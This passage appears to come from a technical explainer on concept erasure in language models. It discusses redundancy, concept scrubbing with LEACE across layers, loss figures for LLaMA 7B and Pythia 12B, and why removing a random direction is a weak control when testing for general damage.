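The study also did not test removing a random direction from Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil used the weak direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B as their control, which does not show how the larger model would respond to losing any other direction. They report that, after the removal, the larger model withdrew its answer without giving another about as often as before (1.5 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0), which is some evidence that the removal did not disrupt the model generally.

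### Redundancy and general damage

If removing a direction changes nothing, the model may not use the concept, or it may have another copy. The copy can be in other directions at the same layer, as in the two-dimensional example, or in the activations of other tokens, where later attention layers can read it. A new probe can detect such copies if it is trained after the removal and tested on fresh examples, at both the edited layer and later ones. If the new probe still detects the concept, the null result is weak evidence about whether the model needs it.

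Removing the concept at every layer gives the model fewer ways to recover it. Belrose and colleagues call this concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE at the first layer, run the edited activations through to the next layer, fit it again there, and so on, because each removal changes the activations that later layers receive. They scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured the average loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

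| Condition | LLaMA 7B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Random directions | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| Orthogonal projection | 3.24 | 4.69 |
| Guessing by word frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.66 |

The orthogonal projection extends removal of the mean difference to concepts with more than two classes. It removes the same linear information as LEACE but raises the loss much more, so it must also damage something other than the concept. LEACE may cause some of this damage too. The scrubbed Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would, and the loss of grammatical information alone can't easily explain that.

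Removing a random direction is a weak control for general damage to the model. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average 1/4,096 of the total variance. A mean difference can contain far more, so removing it can change the activations more. A stricter control removes directions that are unrelated to the concept but whose removal changes the activations as much. Measuring the change in predictions on neutral text would also reveal general damage. Giving the model the correct label back, as Elazar and colleagues did, tests whether the missing concept explains the drop in performance.

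If removing one direction harms a model more than removing random directions does, the model may need that direction itself, or the direction may overlap with others the model needs. Liu removed the mean-difference direction for "overthinking" errors, which are errors on questions the model usually gets right, and accuracy on medical questions fell by 3.6 points (p = 0.01). Removing each of ten random directions separately raised accuracy by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. Liu considers both explanations equally consistent with the data. A version that partly corrected for within-class covariance lowered accuracy by 2.1 points (p = 0.12), which fits the overlap explanation slightly better. Liu attributes the 3.6-point fall to LEACE in the abstract, but says in a footnote that neither version was the full method, which would have changed the activations less.
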